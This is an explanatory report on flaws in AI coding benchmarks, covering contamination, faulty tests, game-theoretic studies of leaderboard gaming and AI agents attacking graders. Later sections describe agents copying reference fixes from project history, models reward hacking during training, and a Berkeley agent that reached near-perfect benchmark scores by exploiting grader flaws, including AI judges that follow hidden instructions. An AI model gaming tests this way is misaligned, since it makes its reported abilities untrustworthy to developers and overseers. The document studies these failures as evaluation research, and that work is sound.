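One task with wide tests came from sympy, a mathematics library. A developer had fixed three faults in one function with a single pull request. The task described only one of the faults, but its tests checked all three.

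The 59.4 percent applies only to difficult problems and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 percent. If no model could honestly pass those 82 and every other problem was sound, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent, only three points above the record. The real limit is less definite, since a model can sometimes guess what a test requires.

OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of the reference fix or the task text for some problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini produced the exact rule for valid usernames that the fix had introduced. Claude reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have leaked them through its questions,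 so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases and reviewed its published examples by hand. OpenAI didn't publish how many problems each model had memorized, so readers can't tell which developer's score benefited most.

Other studies give some idea of the size of the effect. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models named the right file up to 76 percent of the time for SWE-bench problems, against at most 53 percent for other projects. When *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the problems it judged contaminated from SWE-bench Verified, the ten leading entries' scores fell by at most 11.8 percent of their value. On problems that would take a person one to four hours, all ten fell by more than 20 percent, so memory seems to have helped most with the hardest problems.

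OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### Copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI had introduced the new test, SWE-Bench Pro, the previous September (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). It has 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks and 276 tasks from start-ups' private code (Scale Labs, *SWE-Bench Pro*). The public tasks came from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share that software on the same terms. Scale AI reasoned that this would deter companies from training on the code, but it had no way to check whether it did.

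OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 23.3 percent of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro at first, and within eight months the best models reached 80.3 percent. Scale AI's ranking also lists GPT-5 at 41.8 percent under different limits on cost and number of steps, so looser limits, rather than better models, may account for as much as a third of the rise. Developers soon advertised their scores on the new test as well. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) promoted Cognition's coding model by citing its 11 percent improvement on SWE-Bench Pro.

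The test also had a more basic weakness in how Scale AI supplied the tasks. Each came in a container, a sealed copy of the software a project needs, and many containers included the project's full history. An AI agent could use an ordinary command to look up the correct fix there. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, discovered this when it adopted the benchmark in spring 2026. Its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS researchers hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, and warns that stronger models might find other ways to reach the answers.

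In May the start-up Datacurve reviewed about 90 attempts per model to measure how often models used the shortcut, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Copied fixes accounted for about 18 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's successes and 25 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's. Google's models copied in about 1 percent of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Datacurve also judged the grader wrong in about a third of attempts, mostly for rejecting correct work.

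An AI model made these judgements on a modest sample, and Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE. But Datacurve published its data, and the copying was easy to confirm from the agents' commands. Some models copied much more than others, so the weakness could distort the ranking as well as the scores.

In mid-June Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because models had copied fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. Copying can't explain the whole change, because the two benchmarks also had different kinds of tasks.

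### The July audit

OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on 8 July. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the project's code then examined each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This procedure classed 200 tasks, or 27.4 percent of the public set, as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and that review classed 249, or 34.1 percent of the set, as broken. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30 percent.

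Some tests again required details that the task descriptions left out, and some descriptions contradicted the tests. The Decoder reports that one description called for a single space while the hidden test required two. The audit also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 percent of the public tasks, more than twice the agents' figure.

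OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and named no replacement. It asked experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, because tests from real pull requests serve a different purpose.

### Faulty tests, contamination and gaming

A score on either benchmark could be wrong because the tests were faulty, the training data contained the answers, or someone deliberately gamed it. The evidence is strongest for faulty tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026) used two AI judges to look for tests that would reject a reasonable correct fix. On tasks that people had already checked, the judges caught 89 percent of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the sound ones. They flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 percent of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

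Faulty tests of this kind lower scores. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. The loosened tests accepted 61 percent. Each of the 30 leading entries would gain between 33 and 60 solved problems, or 7 to 12 percentage points. These gains are probably somewhat too large, because loosening sound tests in the same way made them accept 29 percent of the patches they had rejected. But the largest gain exceeds the smallest by more than five points, enough to change the order of closely matched models.

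Tests that check too little raise scores. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, whose stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified and changed the rank of all 30 leading entries. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the research group METR, reports that software project maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. METR adds that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

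Faulty tests and contamination can also combine to rank the weaker programmer first, even when the faulty tests lower both models' scores. Suppose 80 of 500 problems require an unstated detail. Model A solves 90 percent of the 420 sound problems and none of the 80, so it solves 378 in total, or 75.6 percent. Model B solves only 85 percent of the sound problems but has memorized the required detail for 30 of the others, so it solves 387, or 77.4 percent. The number 30 is realistic, because OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the setting the test required.

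That detail appeared in public release notes, so a well-read programmer might also remember it. The evidence for contamination is good, but as with HumanEval and MBPP, developers could have trained models on the answers by accident.

Copying a fix from the project's history has the same effect as gaming the benchmark. But the agents did this themselves during the test, and no published evidence shows that their developers wanted them to. Agents later attacked graders more directly.

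### The auditor's own interests

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, decided when to declare it unfit, and had models competing on it throughout. The first audit started from problems that one of OpenAI's own models had failed, which finds tests that are too strict but misses those that are too lenient. The timing of the second audit was also convenient for OpenAI. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the company released GPT-5.6 Sol the same week. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on Artificial Analysis's version of SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

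OpenAI's conclusions hold up well, even though a company in that position has a reason to discredit a test it does badly on. Datacurve had reported serious grading errors before OpenAI did, and Aggarwal and Hu later found a similar share of faulty tasks. The first audit also exposed contamination in OpenAI's own model.

The weaker point of OpenAI's 2026 audit is that, as Ganhotra notes, the company published its findings without labels for the individual tasks. In 2024 it had released its developers' ratings of every problem they screened, and Aggarwal and Hu used them two years later to measure the accuracy of their AI judges. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes the effect of the missing labels on researchers who wanted a clean version of SWE-Bench Pro. They removed 113 tasks for which they had public evidence of a fault, and only one of these came from OpenAI's audit.

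### Scale AI's repairs

Scale AI responded in October 2026 with a revised benchmark, made with Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the faults that AI auditors had flagged. When one engineer corrected an instruction, a second who had seen neither the original task nor the solution had to solve the task from the new text alone.

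| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | Lowers them |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Lowers them |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | Raises them |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Raises them |
| Fault in the grading program or container | 228 | 19 | Lowers them |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

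The 480 tasks make up 66 percent of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but about half of them were flagged for technical faults in the grading setup. Excluding those and the miscellaneous cases leaves 212 tasks, or 29 percent, which is close to OpenAI's figure. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the two audits found the same tasks.

Dan and colleagues attribute the discovery of these faults to stronger agents, which reached problems that earlier ones had not. That is partly fair, since a weak agent fails a task whether or not its tests are sound. But many of the repairs only added to the instructions a requirement that the tests had always enforced. The researchers examined 27 corrected instructions, 18 of which belonged to tasks that no system had solved before. After the correction, all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18.

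One leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of them, about two thirds. The other 114 had added almost 16 percentage points to its score. The revised test lets agents connect only to the model that runs them and grades each patch in a fresh container.

After these repairs, the best systems solve nearly every task. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent, while the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2 percent. Scale AI added a subset of 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9 to 98 percent, but even these don't separate the top four systems. The tasks and their fixes were public before the models' training ended, so some of the near-perfect scores may still reflect memorization.

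### Audit trails and private scores

Ganhotra proposes a rule for all such benchmarks: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The audit trail would be a published record of how a benchmark was checked, what was wrong with it and what its owners removed. It would also list hidden requirements in the tests, precautions against leaks and remaining uncertainty. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, Ganhotra wants developers to publish a separate score for each part.

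Some of this information already appears in small print. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score saying that laboratories had seen "evidence of memorization". Anthropic said in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 launch that its own checks had flagged some problems. These warnings give buyers little to act on without corrected scores, and Ganhotra objects that both companies continued to report the scores.

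An audit trail costs money and can't undo contamination. It could also make a test easier to game, because developers could learn from a list of unstated requirements exactly what the grader checks. That risk seems acceptable for a public benchmark, whose tests anyone can already read. The owner of a hidden test could let an outside auditor inspect the record, or publish it after retiring the questions.

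Launch posts have begun to include results from tests that outsiders can't see. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4. It published no results for competitors' models and no description of the tasks. Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 with its predecessor on an internal coding test, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, promoted its Composer 2.5 model using its own benchmark, CursorBench.

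A company that runs its own private tests can protect the questions from leaks and choose tasks that resemble its customers' work. But outsiders can't check the grading, compare other companies' models or find out whether less flattering internal results exist. They also can't judge whether a gain on Expert-SWE is larger than chance would produce, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many tasks the test has. Luck could easily produce a 4.6-point difference on 100 tasks, but almost certainly not on 2,000.

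### Successors up to December 2026

No single test has taken over from SWE-bench. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records that DeepSWE replaced SWE-Bench Pro in the index in June, and that FrontierCode replaced DeepSWE in October. By November the index had moved to a second version of FrontierCode. Frequent replacement gives developers less time to tune their models to a test, but it also makes scores hard to compare over time.

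Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that more than 20 open-source developers wrote for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. It tests whether a maintainer would accept the code, which addresses the gap METR found. In the index's current version, agents may use the internet but score zero if they look up the original solution. The grading relies partly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products are also ranked, and Cognition sells a coding agent.

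Other successors use material that earlier models are less likely to have seen. *SWE Atlas* (2026), from Scale AI, has experts rewrite the task descriptions. It compared successful solutions with the originals to check for memorisation and found little similarity, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents tasks from private company code, of which the best system solved 38.8 percent. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so its results are weak evidence about programming in general.

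The tasks in the current version of FrontierCode are not public either, so outsiders can't repeat the checks that exposed the faults in its predecessors. Epoch AI now labels each benchmark it follows. It labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

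## Leaderboards studied as games between developers, 2026

Auditors found the faults in the SWE-bench tests only after companies had advertised their scores for months. In 2026 several groups of researchers tried to predict how a leaderboard would fail. They treated it as a game in the economist's sense, in which developers want a high rank and do whatever the ranking rule rewards, and asked which rules would still put the best model first.

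### Hardt's case for a science of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, who helped invent the Ladder algorithm, has written a book on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's introduction to an October 2026 interview about the book gave two examples of a benchmark's influence. In 1987 an American defence agency's speech recognition benchmark showed that the leading AI methods did no better than simple statistics, which helped dry up funding for years. In 2012 a neural network's victory on ImageNet revived the field. Hardt believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but that researchers can fix them, and he wants benchmarking to become a science.

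Such a science would have to explain why flawed benchmarks once worked so well. Chen, Zhang and Hardt point out in *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) that older benchmarks came with a fixed training set, so every competitor trained on the same data. A model that won on one set of images usually did well on others. Language-model benchmarks mostly supply only the test questions, and developers choose their own training data. A developer can train heavily for one benchmark and ignore another, so two tests of similar skills may rank the same models differently.

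Researchers call this kind of practice "training on the test task". A developer could do it, for example, by training a model on imitation GSM8K problems. Few benchmarks forbid it, and Chen and colleagues don't think it is necessarily dishonest, since developers are only responding to what the leaderboard rewards.

### A race that may never settle

In their game, each of n developers has a model with a fixed quality θᵢ, which the developers know and the leaderboard's organiser doesn't. Developer i chooses an amount of task training eᵢ. This raises the model's score, v(θᵢ, eᵢ), but not its quality. The developer's payoff is

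R(rank) − c(eᵢ),

where R(1) is the reward for first place, R(2) the reward for second and so on, and c is the cost of the training.

The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Let gᵣ be the least training that would lift the model in place r above the next one if nobody else trained. The main theorem is that if

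c(gᵣ) < R(r − 1) − R(r)

for any place r, the game has no equilibrium in which each developer settles on a fixed amount of training.

The proof supposes that the developers have settled and finds a contradiction.

1. The scores must be in order of quality, because a stronger model can reach any given score with less training than a weaker one.
2. The weakest model is therefore last. Its training buys nothing, so its developer stops.
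3. The second-weakest model now stays ahead without any training, so its developer stops too. The same argument applies all the way to the top, and nobody trains.
4. But then some developer can overtake a neighbour for less than the higher place is worth, and starts training again.

Suppose first place is worth 10 more than second, and the weaker of two developers can take it by spending 1. The stronger developer spends a little more to win it back, and both keep raising their spending until the weaker would have to spend more than 10 and gives up. The stronger then has no reason to keep training, so it stops too, and the weaker can overtake it for 1 again. Either model may be in first place when someone checks the leaderboard.

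Chen and colleagues write that current benchmarks generally create games like this, a broader claim than the theorem supports. The theorem applies only where the reward for overtaking exceeds the cost, and they measured the cost but not the reward. The condition is plausible when the leading models are nearly tied and first place attracts most of the publicity. The theorem also does not rule out developers choosing their training at random, in which case the weaker model could sometimes finish first.

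### Equal task training before the test

The proposed remedy, tune-before-test, gives every model the same amount of task training, Δ, before the organiser scores it. A model's score becomes v(θᵢ, Δ + eᵢ), where θᵢ is its quality and eᵢ is the task training its developer adds. Training has diminishing returns, so when Δ is large, the developer's extra training raises the score only a little. Once Δ is large enough that the reward for overtaking another model never exceeds the cost of the extra training needed, at any rank, the game has an equilibrium in which no developer adds training and the models are ranked by quality.

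The researchers' formula for the effect of practice shows how quickly the cost can rise. They rescale each score between the model's lowest and highest possible results, and set the log-odds of the rescaled score equal to

α + β log(1 + e),

where α describes the model's starting level and β how fast it learns. For one pair of neighbouring models, they estimated that the weaker would need 13.7 training steps to catch up and that its β was about a third of the stronger model's. If both models have the same lowest and highest results, setting their scores equal shows that after Δ common steps the weaker one needs about

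14.7 × (1 + Δ)³ − (1 + Δ)

further steps. That is 13.7 steps when Δ is 0, about 940 when Δ is 3, and about 1,830 when Δ is 4. If the higher place is worth as much as 1,000 steps of training, four common steps are enough to remove the temptation. Chen and colleagues reach the same figure by an approximation.

They tested their assumptions on Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, using size as a stand-in for quality. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each would have been enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 training steps common to all the models, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more, or about three million examples. The larger number is at best a rough estimate because it comes from extending fitted curves, but even if it were far too high, the increase from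 18 steps would still be large.

The result depends on a stronger model staying ahead whenever models get equal practice, and on its lead growing as the target score rises. This is a safe assumption for small and large versions of the same model, but less safe for models from different companies, because a small model built for programming might gain more from coding practice than a larger general one. Equal training would then favor models that learn well from a little practice, which may not matter to a customer who uses the model as sold. Chen and colleagues accept that their method blurs the distinction between how well a model learns and how well it performs as sold.

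Organisers would also need training questions, which many recent benchmarks lack, and a way to train every model they test. They could easily train models that anyone can download, but they would need a company's cooperation to train a model it offers only over the internet.

### Near-copies on Arena

In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study a developer who enters multiple identical copies of a model. Every copy in their game stays on the public ranking, whereas the 27 Meta versions counted in *The Leaderboard Illusion* were tested privately.

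Each developer has several distinct models and chooses how many copies of each to submit. The payoff is

uᵢ = Σ νᵢ(L) × 1[developer i has the top model on L],

where the sum runs over leaderboards L, such as all models or only downloadable ones, and νᵢ(L) is the value developer i puts on winning each. The bracketed term is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Voters are honest and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so luck is the only source of error.

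An extra copy has two effects. It gives the developer another chance at a lucky score, and it slightly changes everyone's scores because each model now has a new opponent. Hays and colleagues prove that the change to other scores becomes negligible as the numbers of models and votes grow. Their theorem covers any model that has at least a probability δ of winning on leaderboards worth at least ε in total to its developer, where the developer also has at least a probability δ of losing. With enough models and enough votes per pair,

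E[uᵢ with one more copy] > E[uᵢ without it].

The theorem about luck requires many votes. But more votes also reduce the number of models that meet its condition, because fewer contests for first place are still close enough for luck to determine the winner.

If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 percent chance of first place. If one of them instead enters five copies of its model, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36 percent.

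For a more realistic estimate, the researchers treated Arena's scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true qualities and simulated new votes. Under those scores, the top model had only a 58 percent chance of beating the 20th. In the smaller rankings for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which averaged fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, one extra copy raised some models by about eight places. The gains were much smaller in the main text ranking, which has more votes, and almost disappeared for the best models. Copying would therefore mostly help developers in the crowded middle of a specialist ranking.

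### A rule that makes developers choose first

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer must list its own models from best to worst. The site then lowers a model's score to the lowest score of any model at or above it on the developer's list:

corrected score of j = min{estimated score of k : k is j, or the developer listed k above j}.

Cohere's experiment with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069 on Arena, shows the effect. The scores would not have changed if Cohere had listed the higher-scoring copy first, but both copies would have received 1,052 if it had listed the other first. Since Cohere could not know which copy would score higher by chance, the higher of its two scores would on average have been no higher than the score of a single copy.

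Under the new rule, with enough models and votes, a developer can gain at most an arbitrarily small amount ε by submitting any number of copies of a model other than one. If the developers' lists are correct, the rule also cannot increase the largest error in any model's score. In the simulations, copies brought almost no benefit, though a few models still rose by up to about two places. The ranking was also more accurate than Arena's unless the lists contained very many mistakes.

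Developers might have reasons to submit a false list. For example, a company might have a closed model and a slightly weaker downloadable one, and be able to win only the ranking of downloadable models. If it truthfully lists the closed model first, an unluckily low score for that model would pull down the downloadable model's score. The researchers propose applying the correction within each leaderboard separately, which makes an honest list the developer's best choice but could rank the same two models in different orders on different leaderboards. Another version uses the developer's list only when two models' margins of error overlap, so that enough votes can override a wrong list.

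A more serious weakness is that the theorem assumes developers submit everything at once. On a live site, a developer could enter a copy, see its score, then enter another at the top of the developer's list, and repeat until one scores well. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for future work. Arena could make this tactic harder by fixing each developer's order at submission, though a new copy would still have to go somewhere on the list.

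### Three models, five datasets

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark with several datasets as an election. The datasets are the voters, the models are the candidates, and each dataset's vote is a ranking of the models by their scores on it. A developer "bribes" a dataset by training a model on it. In this version, only one developer acts, and it tries to take first place by bribing as few datasets as possible.

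An invented example shows how much the counting rule matters. Model A is the best on all five datasets. Model C is close behind on four but does very badly on the fifth.

| Model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 78 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80 | 1.0 |
| B | 74 | 70 | 72 | 71 | 68 | 71 | 2.8 |
| C | 80 | 77 | 81 | 79 | 28 | 69 | 2.2 |

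Suppose C's developer can raise its score to 100 on any dataset by training on it. C trails A by 55 points in total, 345 to 400. Training on dataset 5 alone adds 72 points, so C moves from last place to first when models are ranked by average score.

Under average rank, only the number of models C passes matters, not the size of its improvement. C's ranks add up to 11 and A's to 5, a difference of 6. Training on dataset 5 moves C from third to first and A from first to second, which reduces the difference by 3. Training on any other dataset moves C from second to first and A from first to second, which reduces it by 2. Training on two datasets therefore reduces the difference by at most 5, so C's developer needs to train on three.

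| Datasets in C's training data | C's average score (A has 80) | C's average rank | A's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 83.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 and 2 | 88 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 5, 2 and 4 | 92.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The general rule for average score works in the same way. If G₁ is the largest possible gain on any dataset, G₂ the next largest and so on, and the target trails the leader by an average of D points over m datasets, the developer needs the smallest k for which

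G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ mD.

The problem is harder to solve for average rank because the same choice of datasets has to defeat every rival at once. Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the choice that takes the fewest resources is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because they found exact answers for two real benchmarks with standard software, and a developer could do the same.

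### The rules on real benchmarks

The two benchmarks were MMLU, with results for 22 models on 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, with Open LLM Leaderboard results for 4,507 models on 24 tasks. Gordienko and colleagues treated each model in turn as the one to promote. They compared average score, median score, average win rate (which gives the same order as average rank when there are no ties) and pairwise majority, under which the winner must equal or beat each rival on half the datasets.

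| Rule | Datasets a typical model needs, MMLU | Datasets a typical model needs, BIG-Bench Hard | Models that need five or fewer, MMLU | Models that need five or fewer, BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 of 57 | 13 of 24 | 14% | 0.98% |
| Median score | 23 of 57 | 12 of 24 | 9% | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 of 57 | 12 of 24 | 5% | 0.33% |
| Average win rate | 44.5 of 57 | 22 of 24 | 5% | 0.49% |

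Gordienko and colleagues emphasise that average win rate is clearly the hardest rule to manipulate for the typical model. The models that need five datasets or fewer are a better guide to the real danger, because a typical model is in the middle of the table and buyers would be suspicious if it suddenly came first. On BIG-Bench Hard, there are about 44 such models under average score, 22 under average win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority therefore does best on this measure, and win rate beats average score by less than the comparison for the typical model suggests.

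The calculation assumes that training on a dataset produces a perfect score without hurting performance elsewhere, and that rivals do not respond. These assumptions favour the cheating developer, who would probably need to train on more datasets than calculated under every rule.

Developers can also game average rank by entering near-copies of their models. In the invented example, C's developer could train on only datasets 5 and 2 and enter a second version that always finishes just behind C. Both versions would beat A on those two datasets, pushing it down to third. A's average rank would worsen from 1.4 to 1.8 while C's stayed at 1.6, so C would win after training on two datasets instead of three. Under average score, the extra version would make no difference. An organiser who changes the rule to resist one kind of gaming can therefore make another kind easier.

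### Competition that may improve the models

In the games above, developers can raise their scores but not their models' quality. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, assume the reverse, that all investment produces real ability. Each of N developers divides its investment among K skills, such as mathematics and coding, and ends up with ability θᵢₖ in skill k. Its payoff is

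uᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − c(total investment),

where j runs over the rivals, wₖ is the weight the leaderboard gives to skill k, and σ turns a lead into a chance of winning a vote. Raman and colleagues ask whether competition for the same weights makes all models alike.

The cosine of the angle between two developers' ability vectors measures how alike they are, and it equals 1 when their strengths are in the same proportion. If two developers turn investment into ability in nearly the same way, differing by at most ε, there is a stable equilibrium in which this cosine is at least 1 − O(ε²). If the investment needed to improve each skill differs enough between them, their abilities must differ.

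In one example, two developers have opposite strengths, and both skills carry equal weight. Investing x produces log(1 + x) of ability in a developer's strong skill and a quarter as much in its weak one, and each unit of investment costs 1/18. In equilibrium, each developer invests one unit in its strong skill and nothing in its weak one. Slightly more investment in the strong skill would then return 1/18 per unit, equal to its cost, while investment in the weak skill would return only 1/36.

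This game settles because a small lead only slightly improves a developer's chance of winning, and because the researchers assume strongly diminishing returns. In Chen and colleagues' game, the smallest lead can earn the whole prize. Real rewards include both kinds. A bet on Arena's top model pays only if that model is first, whereas customers spread their business across more models. On OpenRouter, models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70 percent of the usage that Raman and colleagues could match to Arena's scores.

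They also examined Arena's scores for 422 models between March 2024 and September 2026. When a developer released a new model, it tended to improve 4.8 points more in a category for every 10 points further the developer had been behind the leader there. From July 2024 to September 2026, the leader's advantage shrank by 53 percent over the 10th-ranked model and by 66 percent over the 50th. Some specialisation remained. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was consistently stronger or weaker than its overall level would predict.

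Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused any of this. Arena scores also can't show how much of the catching up was real, because developers who learned to please voters would close the gaps in the same way. Whatever the cause, the other games matter more when the top models are close, because it takes less task training to overtake a rival and a copy with a lucky score can rise further in the ranking.

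### Current practice

Most multi-task benchmarks still rank models by average score. MTEB, a benchmark for programs that turn text into numbers, uses a points system equivalent to average rank. HELM, a Stanford University project that tests language models, began with average win rate, the rule that did best in the study by Gordienko and colleagues, but used average score for a new leaderboard in 2025. According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM's organisers disliked that a model's win rate depended on which other models they included and that tiny score differences could change it.

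Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hays and colleagues name a leaderboard that has adopted their proposals. The closest precedent for self-ranking is a 2023 peer-review experiment at the ICML conference, in which authors ranked their own papers. Arena's April 2026 policy relies on fresh votes after a model's release. Hays and colleagues even recommend private testing so that developers can learn to rank their own models, provided that fresh votes replace the earlier ones. But fresh votes don't stop a developer from releasing several near-copies of a model and benefiting from whichever gets the luckiest score.

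### Investors, reputation and secrecy

In Chen and colleagues' game, the rewards for each rank are fixed from outside. *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, examines how AI development is funded. Investors' beliefs help set the rewards in these games. The difference in reward between first and second place would grow if investors took ranks at face value, but if they discounted high ranks on benchmarks that are easy to practise for, it would shrink and the race could settle without a new ranking rule.

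Reputation would have a similar effect. Suppose a developer who games a leaderboard has a probability q of being caught and would then lose B. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

c(gᵣ) + qB < R(r − 1) − R(r).

In the earlier example with a prize of 10 and a cost of 1, a 50 percent chance of losing 20 would be enough to deter the weaker developer. Meta's experience with Llama 4 suggests that gaming a leaderboard can bring real losses, but they depend on the method. Substituting a different model embarrasses a company, while practising on similar questions breaks no rule and may do it no harm.

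Secrecy also affects developers' choices. Chen and colleagues assume that developers know the quality of one another's models, and Gordienko and colleagues assume that rivals' scores stay fixed. In practice, a company doesn't know what its competitors will release next month. It can't aim to beat them narrowly, so it may train its model much harder to leave a margin, or decide that competing isn't worthwhile.

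Buyers also disagree about what makes a model good. Chen and colleagues judge a ranking by whether it follows a single quality, but a law firm and a games studio may reasonably rank the same two models in opposite orders. Hays and colleagues allow for many leaderboards. Raman and colleagues allow for many skills but give them the same weights for everyone. If buyers had their own rankings, developers would gain less from coming first on any one of them, and so would have less reason to game it.

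None of the four games lets a developer choose between improving a model and gaming its score, the central choice in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. They also assume that the organiser acts in good faith. Chen and colleagues' organiser wants only a correct ranking at the lowest cost, whereas Arena earns its income from companies it ranks. Such an organiser might hesitate to adopt a rule its largest customers dislike, even if the rule produced a better ranking.

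## AI agents that go after the grader, 2025 to 2026

By 2025, the AI system being tested could game its own score, something only developers can do in the four leaderboard games. A coding or security test gives an AI agent a computer to work on, often with internet access, and that computer may hold the answers or the program that records the score. The agent may then raise its score in a way no developer intended, as some agents did when they copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro.

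Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading or the setup instead of doing the task as intended. In 2022, researchers considered models too weak to do this, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores.

### How training can encourage cheating

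Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt that fools the grader gets the same reward as a genuine solution.

The effect should be worst on hard tasks. Suppose a model attempts an easy task 1,000 times, solves it honestly 600 times and fools the grader 30 times. Fewer than 5 percent of the rewarded attempts are cheats. If it attempts a hard task 1,000 times, solves it honestly only 20 times and still fools the grader 30 times, 60 percent of the rewarded attempts are cheats.

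*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the AI safety research institute MIRI, reprints written reasoning in which OpenAI models decided to cheat during training, including the line "This hack can satisfy the test." *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a more systematic 2026 study, gave 13 models tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took shortcuts most often, at a rate of 13.9 percent, far more than DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without the same reinforcement learning. But Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, and its Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of zero, so the training doesn't make cheating inevitable.

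### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026 Hao Wang and four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an agent they had built could score points on eight well-known agent benchmarks by cheating, without doing any of the tasks. According to Buntz (2026), *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, the agent scored 100 percent on six of them (one after rounding), about 98 percent on GAIA, and 73 percent on OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use ordinary desktop software.

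The following month, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, extended the work to ten benchmarks and sorted the weaknesses into eight types. Five concern the boundary between the agent and the grader: the two share an environment, the agent can reach the answers, the grader runs material the agent supplied, the grader accepts reports the agent could have altered, or the agent has more permissions than it needs. The other three concern the scoring. An AI judge may follow instructions hidden in an answer, a text comparison may be too loose, or the scoring rules may omit part of the task. The team found 219 separate flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks.

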